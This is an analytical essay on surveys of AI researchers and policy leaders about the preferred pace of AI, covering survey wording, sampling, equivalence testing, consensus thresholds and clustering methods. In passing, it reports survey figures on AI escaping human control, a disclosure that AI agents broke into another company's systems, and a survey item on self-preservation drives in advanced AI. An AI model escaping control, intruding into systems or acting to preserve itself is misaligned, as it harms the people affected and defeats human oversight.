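A pseudonymous critic, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress has been rapid, and 20% likely to pick it by mistake if it hasn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

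$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 36\%.$$

An expert's best prediction of the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" also depends on how the institute scores it. On similar assumptions, titotal estimates that the best answer is about 35% if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and about 20% if it grows in proportion to the error. An expert who believes rapid progress has a 23% chance could therefore reasonably answer 20%, 35% or 36%, depending on the exact question and the scoring.

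Most panellists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what panellists were supposed to predict. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread it. The 23% therefore probably combines ordinary probabilities with predictions of a vote.

The institute accepted the criticism and had changed its wording by early December 2025. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly, but it can't show what the experts believed about AI.

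Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, defended asking panellists to predict how the panel would vote. He argued that even a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what his peers will say, and the institute can reward him if he is accurate. Titotal replied that a prediction of 50% might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. A vote does make the predictions possible to score, as Karger says, but titotal is right that the predictions alone don't show what experts think will happen. Titotal suggests also asking panellists for their own probability, which is how Michael and colleagues combined the two kinds of question. Karger also objected that the error affected one question and did not undermine the report's five main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't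 invalidate the other results.

Similar slips are still easy to make. In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, assuming the panel does agree by then, a median year of 2050. The newsletter forecastingresearch reported this under a heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. Because the institute had defined AGI in some detail, the panel's verdict should be closer to the truth than in the vote on "rapid" progress. But the 2050 forecast leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would reach an overall probability of 50% only in the late 2050s.

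Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly complains that the published summary of Wave 5 lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it supplied the panel's superforecasters and sells human forecasting.

In Wave 8, the institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On the scale it used, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Because a panel, unlike a one-off survey, can question the same people again, a change in who responded can't explain this rise.

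These are forecasts, as are the results of the next two waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, which included a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. For Wave 10, in June and July 2026, panellists predicted what the world would be like after slow or rapid AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, but expected global life satisfaction to be about the same either way.

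An expert who predicts ten more years of life has a strong reason to want rapid progress, but may still think the risks too high. The institute could ask panellists which speed they prefer, and have them guess what share of the panel prefers each speed. It could score the guesses within weeks against the panel's own answers.

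## Surveying policy leaders and comparing them with researchers

The lists of conference authors used to survey AI researchers don't help find policy leaders, the people who write AI laws, budgets and military plans. Much less is known about what policy leaders privately think of the pace of AI. The clearest evidence comes from one survey of 111 people, and policy leaders and AI researchers did not answer the same question about preferred speed in any of the surveys below.

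### Reaching people in government

"Policy leader" can mean a senator, the aide who drafts her bill, the Pentagon official who decides which AI systems to buy, or the retired general who advises them. No register lists all such people. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with experience in defence, intelligence, diplomacy and related fields for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The team found them through professional contacts, who then suggested others. It sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires. The 32% response rate is about twice what AI Impacts achieved, but the list consisted of people the institute already knew or had heard about.

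The foreword presents the sample size as a safeguard against respondents being "overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces chance error, but inviting more people from the same network does not reduce bias. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more careful in their methods chapter, where they warn that people who consider AI an important issue may be overrepresented.

Legislators are easy to list, but their staff may answer surveys sent to them. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) wrote to all 7,355 state legislators in the United States in December 2021, and 129 "legislative offices", less than 2%, took part. The published percentages describe "state legislators", although some answers may have come from aides. Punchbowl News makes the same substitution more openly in *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, basing the headline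 on a survey of senior congressional staff.

An aide knows what a member says in public but may know little about the member's private doubts, so surveys of staff are better evidence of members' official positions than of their personal views.

Officials may give an official position even when answering for themselves. The Pentagon declared in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A Pentagon official who wants AI to slow down has to contradict her employer to say so. IST promised confidentiality, which should help, but 16 of its 111 respondents answered in an interview, so at least one other person heard their answers.

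Surveys of Congress also get few replies. The Congressional Management Foundation invited more than 2,700 senior staff to take part in the 2023 survey for *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), and 138 did. LegBranch describes a 2017 survey of congressional staff that drew 441 responses from the 8,485 people contacted and had a stated margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. That margin accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that the roughly 95% who didn't answer hold different views.

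Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports on a larger survey, in which the consultancy Penta Group polled 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Of those surveyed, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. But the published results are about how policymakers use AI, and someone who uses it every day can still want its development to slow down.

Turnover makes old survey results hard to use. Nearly all the state legislators' seats have been up for election since the 2021 survey, so different answers today could come from new members as easily as from members changing their minds. Researchers also come and go, but no election replaces many of them at once based on their opinions.

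### What the surveys asked

Four other surveys add to IST's. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank and membership organisation, surveyed foreign policy experts, and Brandt and Segal report the results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers local government, and Jacobson and colleagues cover the states. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides.

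| Survey | Who answered | When | Subject closest to preferred speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national security practitioners and experts | 30 April–15 July 2026 | Balance between speed and safety |
| Brandt and Segal | 362 foreign policy experts, 237 of whom answered all sections | 30 April–16 June 2026 | None; the questions on AI ask for forecasts |
| *Local US officials' views* | Random samples of 524 and 504 local officials | 2022 and 2023 | Impacts and governance of AI |
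| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 state legislative offices | December 2021–early 2022 | Innovation against social and ethical risks |
| HillFaith | Congressional aides, number not given | Reported by 3 February 2026 | Federal or state regulation |

In the IST survey, 38% of respondents chose a balanced approach. Another 27% leaned toward speed and 2% would strongly prioritise it, while 20% leaned toward safety and 12% would strongly prioritise it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution. Safety leads speed by 32% to 29%, a difference of three or four people. Even in a random sample of 111, the margin of error on that difference would be about 14 points, so the survey can't show which side is larger among national security practitioners.

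The survey is better evidence against enthusiasm for maximum speed. Only two or three respondents chose that option. If the sample had been random, a count that low would imply that less than about 7% of the whole group favored maximum speed. Network recruitment could have missed some enthusiasts, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them for most of the group to hold that view.

Another weakness is that the question sets speed against safety. It has no good answer for an official who thinks the greatest danger is that China will develop advanced AI first, and who therefore sees speed as a form of safety. Such officials could easily end up under "balanced", along with people who are satisfied with the present pace and people who have no opinion. It is also unclear what respondents were balancing, because the finding refers to the speed of AI development, while the chart's caption refers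 to a trade-off in AI regulation.

Another question, which came closer to measuring what kind of AI respondents want, offered four combinations of autonomy and generality. Only 10% would prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose systems. Another 28% chose general-purpose systems with low autonomy, 28% narrow systems with high autonomy, and 22% narrow systems with low autonomy. This suggests little support for the most ambitious kind of system, although someone who prefers narrow systems could still want military ones built as fast as possible.

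54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce that risk. Some wrote that the country should concentrate on winning, while others would move resources into arms control. 61% supported agreements to limit AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed them. Many national security practitioners evidently see the rivalry as dangerous, but we can't infer from this whether they would race faster or try to end the race.

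CFR asked respondents only what they expected. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, covers how many actors will be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035, who will set standards and whether AI will make war between great powers more likely. It has no question on how fast AI should advance. On the number of actors, 46% expected the ability to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal say the split probably reflects a disagreement about whether scaling will keep working. That is plausible, but CFR didn't ask respondents about scaling. In the full results, they also say that respondents may have understood the spread of AI in different ways.

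The CFR result depends heavily on the respondents' ages. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected concentration. The published shares imply that about 57% of the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64 did. CFR would have found the opposite majority if it had counted only this younger group, whose ages are those at which most officials are still working.

Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to choose between two views. One was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks won't be too hard to address. The other was that those risks are a major concern that innovators need to take more seriously. Seventy-three percent chose the second view. But a legislator can believe both that the benefits are tremendous and that the risks are a major concern, and taking bias or privacy more seriously needn't mean slowing down.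 The 96% support for careful management of AI is even weaker evidence of attitudes toward speed, since hardly anyone would oppose it. The 65% preference for starting to regulate immediately instead of waiting is more informative. All of these answers predate ChatGPT.

In the aides' survey, 57% preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, and 37% preferred federal rules alone. If the question used the word "reasonable", it made that option sound better than the others. The survey also covered who should regulate, so the answers don't show how strict aides want the rules to be. An aide might want state rules because she expects them to be tougher, or because she wants her own state to attract AI companies.

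In another survey of senior congressional staff, a forecast could easily be mistaken for a preference. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (April 2026) found that only 11% of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass during the current Congress. An aide who has worked on such a bill for a year and hopes it passes could still doubt that it will.

### Who decides and who advises

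State legislators vote on state laws that can require AI developers to test their systems or publish safety plans. Congressional aides draft bills and advise the members who vote on them. There are about 12,000 aides, with an average age of 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies article *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). The most junior aides probably have little influence over AI policy.

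IST's respondents are more senior. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former directors at the National Security Council, and 87% have worked for the US government. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't separate current employees from former ones. Mauro's account of the launch event, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes co-author Bridget Williams as saying that the group includes many serving officials. Without a number, we can't tell whether the results mainly describe current or former decision-makers.

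Most CFR respondents either advise government or work outside it. Of the 232 who described themselves, 12% (about 28 people) worked in national government, and 43% worked in the private sector, including 10% in AI laboratories or infrastructure. These experts may influence officials, but their average opinion doesn't represent the government's.

The survey of local officials had the best sampling method of the five because it drew its samples at random, but it covers the officials with the least control over the pace of AI. They decide whether their town buys an AI system but have no say in how fast a laboratory trains one, and 57% of those surveyed thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in their job. None of the five surveys includes enough members of Congress, cabinet secretaries or White House staff to estimate their views separately.

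### Sponsors and headlines

The Future of Life Institute paid for much of IST's work and was a partner in the project. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A sponsor with this aim has reasons to prefer some questions to others, though its survey may still be honest, and other organisations may never have paid for one.

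One example is the question behind IST's headline, in which respondents stated how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. They had also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050. The published results include no question about how much risk of losing that lead society should accept in return for more caution, though a sponsor worried mainly about China might have asked only that question.

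The survey was not entirely one-sided, since it also asked where AI could most help the military and the government and let respondents name threats from rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and its partners were more clearly selective in how they summarised the results. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that a majority of national security experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. That majority is 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions (61%), or 31% of all 111 respondents. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for the risk and their limit, such as 1% to 5%, so some of them may think the risk is below their limit.

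The press release also states that 33% of respondents expect AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full results, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave for this. According to Mauro, the lead author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape control, although half of them had put the chance at 33% or less. The press release also describes the 93% of cybersecurity respondents who favoured some regulatory standard as supporters of mandatory regulation. These may all be innocent mistakes, but each makes the respondents sound more alarmed or more supportive of regulation than their answers indicate.

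The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported CFR's survey, whose questionnaire also contains a slanted phrase. Respondents ranked four possible sources of escalation, one of which was competitive pressure leading to "reckless deployment decisions". Respondents who think competition leads to fast but sensible deployment had no way to say so. Jacobson and colleagues report no specific funding, which removes a sponsor's influence but not the influence of their own interests.

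### What a comparison with researchers requires

In October 2023, 35% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey preferred slower progress. In 2026, 32% of IST's respondents leaned toward safety or strongly prioritised it. These similar percentages don't establish that researchers and policy leaders agree, because the first is about the pace of progress and the second is about prioritising safety.

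The surveys are hard to compare because they asked different questions, two and a half years apart. One asked which global rate of progress would make people most optimistic, while the other asked them to weigh speed against safety. Even a gap of a few months can affect the answers. IST stopped collecting responses on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems. In November, Sandle reported that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Setting that figure beside IST's 32% might suggest that researchers are much more cautious than security officials, but that summer's incidents may have alarmed both groups.

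Identical wording in the same week would still not be enough if the two groups understood the words differently. Survey methodologists call the required property measurement invariance: people with the same attitude should have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. For an answer on a numerical scale, a simple model is

$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g\eta + \varepsilon,$$

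where $x$ is the answer, $\eta$ is the speed the person really prefers and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The number $\lambda_g$ is how strongly answers in group $g$ follow the real preference, and $\tau_g$ is the average answer of people in that group for whom $\eta$ is zero. A comparison of the groups' averages is fair only if both $\lambda_g$ and $\tau_g$ are the same in each.

There is good reason to doubt this for the word "speed". In the IST survey, 59% named the speed of response to AI threats as one of the most significant gaps in the country's defences, and many complained about slow military purchasing. When asked whether AI should move faster, a respondent with these concerns may think of the Pentagon adopting it, while a researcher thinks of laboratories training new models. Suppose both groups have the same average preference about laboratories, but officials score half a point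 higher on a five-point scale because they are thinking about purchasing. The survey would show a half-point difference in attitudes toward laboratories that doesn't exist. If officials really preferred slower laboratories by half a point, the same confusion would hide the difference.

With a single question, investigators can't tell a difference in $\tau_g$ from a difference in preference, so they need several questions about the same attitude. They first check that answers to the questions correlate in both groups. Next they check whether a model that keeps each question's $\lambda$ equal across groups fits about as well as one that lets it vary, and then they do the same for $\tau$. If only one question behaves differently between groups, they can drop it or allow for the difference.

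A cheaper check is to have both groups rate the same imaginary people. Investigators could describe Ines, who wants twenty years to pass before AI does most of her job but opposes a pause by her own employer, and ask whether she favours slower, unchanged or faster progress. If most researchers answer "slower" and most officials answer "unchanged", the two groups are using the scale differently.

### How large a gap the samples could reveal

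Even with perfect questions, failing to find a difference doesn't show agreement, because a small survey misses most differences. Jacobson and colleagues, for example, cite the lack of a statistically significant difference between the parties as evidence of bipartisan agreement that regulation should start now. They also describe levels of concern about social and ethical risks as similar, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans calling them a major concern. But with only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, the survey can't show whether the parties agreed. The 95% interval for the gap in concern runs from 10 points lower among Democrats to 22 points higher.

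To show agreement, investigators use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the largest gap they would consider negligible, say 10 points in either direction. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the true gap and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside those limits. This amounts to testing the gap against each limit at the usual 5% level.

Suppose a team put the AI Impacts question on speed to 111 randomly chosen policy leaders and compared them with 646 randomly chosen researchers, the number of usable answers in 2023. If about 35% of each group wants slower progress, the standard error of the gap is

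$$\sqrt{0.35\times0.65\left(\frac{1}{111}+\frac{1}{646}\right)}\approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points.

| With 111 policy leaders and 646 researchers | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Margin of error for the policy leaders alone | About 9 |
| True gap that the team would have an 80% chance of detecting | About 14 |
| Smallest gap the team could rule out if both samples gave the same share | About 8 |
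| Limit within which it would have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, if the groups really agree | About 14 |

If the real figures of 32% and 35% had come from such a study, the result would have been inconclusive. The 90% interval for the gap would run from about 11 points fewer policy leaders wanting slower progress to about 5 points more. The team couldn't claim a difference, because the interval includes zero, or equivalence within 10 points, because it extends beyond that limit.

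Recruiting through contacts adds uncertainty because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. If respondents came in groups of three and the correlation between opinions within a group were 0.3, 111 people would provide as much information as $111/(1+2\times0.3)$, or about 69, independent respondents. The margin of error for the policy leaders would grow from 9 points to about 11, and this doesn't account for people the network never reached.

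### The nearest existing comparisons

No existing pair of surveys meets all these conditions for preferred speed. The closest pairs each fail on something different.

| Policy group and comparison group | Same questions | Same period | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST's practitioners and AI Impacts' researchers | No | No | Different questions, 2.5 years apart |
| State legislators and technology workers | Many | Roughly | The technology workers aren't AI researchers |
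| Foreign policy specialists and AI or computer science researchers in the CFR survey | Yes | Yes | Forecasts only, and very few people |
| Policy specialists and computer scientists on the LEAP forecasting panel | Yes | Yes | Forecasts only |

To allow comparison, Jacobson and colleagues took many of their questions word for word from an earlier study of the public and "experts", *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2021). The experts in that study were 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. They supported using AI more than the public did, but they were not the people who publish AI research or train the largest models.

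CFR surveyed both kinds of expert at once. About 65 respondents worked mainly in international relations or security, and about 39 in AI or computer science research. With groups that small, the gap between them would have to be about 27 points for even a well-worded question on speed to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

LEAP allows a better comparison because its 119 policy specialists and 76 computer scientists answer the same questions in the same weeks. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the panel's expert groups, but these were differences in forecasts rather than attitudes. The policy specialists are also not necessarily decision-makers. If LEAP added a question on preferred speed, it could reliably detect a gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

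A survey would need about 280 randomly chosen policy leaders to show that they are within 10 points of researchers, if 646 researchers answered the same question. Showing that the two groups are within 5 points would take about 1,560 people in each group, almost three times the membership of Congress.

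## Deciding whether a spread of answers amounts to consensus

Two groups can have the same average opinion even if each is sharply divided. So before asking whether researchers agree with policy leaders, investigators need to know whether researchers agree with one another, and how much disagreement a consensus allows.

### What an average can hide

Suppose half the staff of a laboratory want much slower progress and half want much faster progress. On a scale from 1 ("much slower") to 5 ("much faster"), their average is 3, the current speed, even though nobody chose it. If one additional employee chose 3, the median would also be 3.

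The October 2023 AI Impacts answers have a median of 3 and an average of 3.15, although only 27% of respondents chose the current speed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI professionals, shows a similar pattern. Responses to the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about averaged 2.98 on a five-point scale, almost exactly the midpoint, yet 42% agreed. The standard deviation, which describes how far answers typically lie from the average, was 1.31. It would be 0 if everyone had given the same answer and 1.41 if the answers had been spread evenly over the five options.

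### Choosing a threshold

Investigators who run Delphi studies have to define consensus explicitly. They put the same questions to a panel of experts over several anonymous rounds and show them a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. They usually count a statement as agreed once a set share of the panel accepts it, often between 70% and 80%.

Some organisers also require that few panellists disagree. Medical researchers who use Delphi panels to decide what clinical trials should measure often require at least 70% of the panel to rate an outcome's importance 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale, and fewer than 15% to rate it 1 to 3. The AI Impacts answers on speed would fail any similar test, since 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster.

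Whether to set the threshold for consensus at 70% or 75% is a judgment call, but it can decide the result. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 72% of NLP researchers agreed that their field focuses too much on scale, 73% that AI could plausibly transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 74% that private firms have too much influence. All three views count as consensus at a threshold of 70%, but none do at 75%. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so each true share could be above or below either threshold.

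A threshold can also make a small change look like a turning point. Grace and colleagues report that the share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Someone using a 70% threshold could announce that a consensus had formed in 2023, even though most of the rise came between 2016 and 2022 and the two-point rise after that could easily be chance.

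If investigators choose the threshold after seeing the answers, they can call almost anything a consensus. Field lists four points of consensus without having set a threshold. Only 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, and 57% agreed that some AI systems may deserve moral concern. A 70% threshold would exclude both points but include the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which 77% agreed with. The fourth point might also qualify, because only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, though some of the other 83% may have been neutral.

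### How merging options changes the story

Investigators also have to decide beforehand which answers to group together. The headlines below are all true of the same 646 answers to the AI Impacts question on speed.

| How the options are grouped | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, current, faster | 35%, 27%, 38% | Researchers split three ways on speed |
| Faster against the rest | 38% to 62% | Most researchers don't want AI to speed up |
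| Slower against the rest | 35% to 65% | Most researchers don't want AI to slow down |
| Current speed against any change | 27% to 73% | Nearly three in four want a different speed |
| Within one step of the current speed against "much slower" or "much faster" | 79% to 21% | Four in five want roughly the current speed |

The last two groupings both pass a 70% threshold, although their headlines seem to contradict each other. Grace and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting all five shares and saying that researchers disagreed about the direction but few wanted a drastic change.

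O'Donovan and colleagues merge options in a way that favours one side. They call researchers positive about AI because 87% said that its benefits outweigh or balance its risks. But someone who thinks risks and benefits are equal isn't obviously positive, and one could just as well count these people with the 9% who said that the risks are greater. The 87% figure shows that few researchers thought AI did more harm than good, but not how many thought it did more good than harm.

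Combining "agree" and "weakly agree" can also hide how strongly respondents agree. In the NLP survey, 30% agreed or weakly agreed that funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7% chose "agree".

### Agreement as a single number

An index of agreement uses all the options, so nobody has to merge them. William Tastle and Mark Wierman proposed one in 2007 for answers that have a natural order. It is

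$$C = 1+\sum_i p_i\log_2\left(1-\frac{|x_i-\mu|}{d}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$, $x_i$ is the number of that option, $\mu$ is the average answer and $d$ is the distance between the lowest and highest options, here 4. An answer equal to the average takes nothing away from $C$. An answer half the length of the scale away from it takes away its full share, because $\log_2 0.5=-1$.

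The published AI Impacts percentages add up to 101 because of rounding, so the table divides each by 101.

| Answer | Share | Distance from the average of 3.15 | Logarithm | Share × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 0.050 | 2.15 | −1.11 | −0.055 |
| Somewhat slower | 0.297 | 1.15 | −0.49 | −0.145 |
| Current speed | 0.267 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| Somewhat faster | 0.228 | 0.85 | −0.35 | −0.079 |
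| Much faster | 0.158 | 1.85 | −0.90 | −0.142 |

The last column adds up to about −0.44, so $C$ is 0.56. $C$ would be 1 if everyone gave the same answer, 0.43 if answers were spread evenly over the five options, and 0 if they were split equally between "much slower" and "much faster". With 646 answers, chance could move the result by about 0.03 either way. Researchers' answers were therefore somewhat closer together than evenly spread answers would be, mainly because so few chose "much slower".

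The political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a different measure in 2001. It divides a bar chart of the answers into horizontal slices, so that each slice has the same number of answers for every option it includes. On a five-point scale, a slice that includes a single option scores 1. Slices of two, three, four and five neighbouring options score 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A gap between options lowers a slice's score, and a slice with only the two extremes scores −1. The measure is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of answers in each slice.

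For the AI Impacts percentages, 25 of the 101 points are in a slice of all five options, 44 in a slice of four, 21 in a slice of three, 8 in a slice of two and 3 in a slice of one. The result is

$$\frac{25\times0+44\times0.25+21\times0.5+8\times0.75+3\times1}{101}\approx0.30.$$

The two measures don't always rank the same sets of answers in the same order.

| Answers | Tastle and Wierman | Van der Eijk |
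|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the same option | 1 | 1 |
| Half "somewhat slower", half "somewhat faster" | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| AI Impacts, five options | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Even spread over five options | 0.43 | 0 |
| 80% "much slower", 20% "much faster" | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| AI Impacts, merged into three options | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Half "much slower", half "much faster" | 0 | −1 |

A group with two moderate camps and nobody in between scores slightly higher than the AI Impacts respondents on Tastle and Wierman's index, because its members are all fairly close to the average. Van der Eijk's measure scores the group lower because of the gap in the middle. Van der Eijk's measure is better for deciding whether a field has split into camps, but Tastle and Wierman's may be better for deciding whether its members could accept a compromise.

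Tastle and Wierman's index can't replace a threshold for consensus. If 80% of researchers wanted much slower progress and 20% wanted much faster progress, most people would call that a clear majority for slowing down, yet the index would be lower than if answers were spread evenly across the scale. The index also stays the same if "slower" and "faster" are swapped, so it can't show what people agree on.

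Merging the AI Impacts answers into slower, current and faster cuts the index from 0.56 to 0.26, even though the underlying answers are the same, because the merged scale treats "somewhat slower" and "somewhat faster" as opposite extremes. An even spread over three options would score 0.33, so the answers show more agreement than an even spread on the original scale but less on the merged one. Published benchmarks can mislead because the score for an even spread depends on the number of options. The documentation of the statistical software Stan describes the index in reverse, as a measure of dissent, and gives 0.5 for an even spread, but the exact value is 0.57 with five options and 0.67 with three.

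Tastle and Wierman's index also treats all steps on the scale as equally large. If researchers see the gap between "much slower" and "somewhat slower" as far larger than the gap between "somewhat slower" and the current speed, the index understates how far apart they are. *Statistics of Ordinal Variation* defines a class of other measures for ordered answers. An investigator who can choose among several indices after seeing the data has the same freedom as one who can move a threshold.

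### The main lines of disagreement

A group may be split on every question and still have no camps, if people who agree on one question don't tend to agree on the others. Finding camps requires asking the same people many questions and comparing their answers.

Principal component analysis looks for combinations of answers that vary together. It turns person $i$'s answers $x_{i1}, x_{i2},\ldots$ into one score,

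$$s_i=\sum_j w_jx_{ij},\qquad \sum_j w_j^2=1,$$

using the weights $w_j$ that spread people's scores out as much as possible. The next component does the same, but its scores must be uncorrelated with those of the component before it. Each component explains some share of the total variance in the answers.

Michael and colleagues coded answers to their 32 statements from −1 for "disagree" to 1 for "agree", with 0 for people who took no side. They added demographic details, which brought the total to 101 features. The leading component, which they named "scaling maximalism", explained 11.7% of the variance. People who scored high on it tended to say that language models could understand language, that the carbon footprint of training was not a major concern, that the field did not focus too much on scale, and that solving its problems would not require explicit linguistic structure.

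The next component, "concern about fast progress", explained 5.5% of the variance. High scorers tended to think that AGI should be a priority for the field, that recent progress was moving towards it, and that releasing an easily misused system was unethical.

The team chose the names "scaling maximalism" and "concern about fast progress", and they should be interpreted with some care. The statement that scaling would solve practically any important problem is not among the five features most strongly associated with "scaling maximalism". None of the statements most strongly associated with "concern about fast progress" says that progress is too fast, so someone who thinks that AGI matters and is getting closer could score highly on it and still want AGI sooner.

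Because the scores on the two components are uncorrelated, believers in scaling were about as likely as sceptics to score highly on concern. The researchers therefore did not divide neatly into cautious sceptics and eager believers. Ines, who doubts that scaling is enough but is alarmed by what is coming, would not have been unusual.

Most of the disagreement lay elsewhere. The first eight components explained 41% of the variance, and it took 34 to explain 80%. Michael and colleagues conclude that dividing researchers into a few opposing camps, such as pro-scale and anti-scale, would miss much of the disagreement within each camp. Demographic characteristics were also only weakly correlated with opinions. The strongest correlation was −0.25, between working in industry and thinking that private firms have too much influence.

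Principal component analysis assumes that weighted sums of answers are a sensible way to describe opinions, and it always produces a leading component, even from noise. If 327 people answered 32 equally variable but unrelated statements, that component would explain about 5% of the variance by chance. With 101 such features, it would explain about 2%. The 11.7% is far above both figures, so the division over large models was real. The 5.5% is less secure, but the team could check it by shuffling the answers to each question among respondents many times and measuring the leading component each time.

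Even if the "scaling maximalism" component is real, respondents may not fall into two camps. Their scores could vary as height does, with one large cluster in the middle and a few enthusiasts and sceptics at the ends. One has to plot the scores to find out.

Principal component analysis can also miss a consensus entirely. If everyone gives the same answer to a question, the answers have no variance and contribute to no component. In the NLP survey, 89% agreed that research in their field had been good for the world. This is one of the clearest agreements in the data, but it has very little effect on the components.

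### Hidden groups

Latent class analysis starts from the assumption that the population does consist of separate groups, whose membership nobody can observe directly. Within a group, each answer has a fixed probability and a person's answers are otherwise unrelated to one another. The probability of a full set of answers $y$ is then

$$P(y)=\sum_k \pi_k\prod_j P(y_j\mid k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the size of group $k$. Latent profile analysis works the same way for ratings on a numerical scale.

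Suppose 40% of researchers belong to a worried group and 60% to a relaxed one. In the worried group, 80% expect mass job losses and 70% expect dangerous misuse. In the relaxed group, the shares are 30% and 20%. Ines expects both. The probability that she belongs to the worried group is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8\times0.7}{0.4\times0.8\times0.7+0.6\times0.3\times0.2}\approx86\%.$$

In practice the analyst knows only the answers. Software searches for the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduce them. The analyst repeats the search with two groups, three groups and so on, and usually chooses the number of groups that fits best after a penalty for complexity.

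In a 2025 article, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard applied latent profile analysis to the answers of 2,352 AI scientists and compared the scientists with members of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
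| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Ambiguous" seems to mean that people saw moderate risks and moderate benefits, as it did in *Whose AI?*, an earlier study of the American public by Bao, Krause and colleagues. A single question on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks could easily put ambivalent and ambiguous scientists, who together make up 70% of the sample, in the same neutral category. But a scientist who expects AI both to cure diseases and to cause disasters has very different reasons for caring about its speed than one who expects little of either.

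The scientists are grouped by the risks and benefits they perceive, not by the speed they prefer. But the positive group made up only a fifth of the sample, so if most of these scientists favoured speed, many who favoured it must also have seen serious risks.

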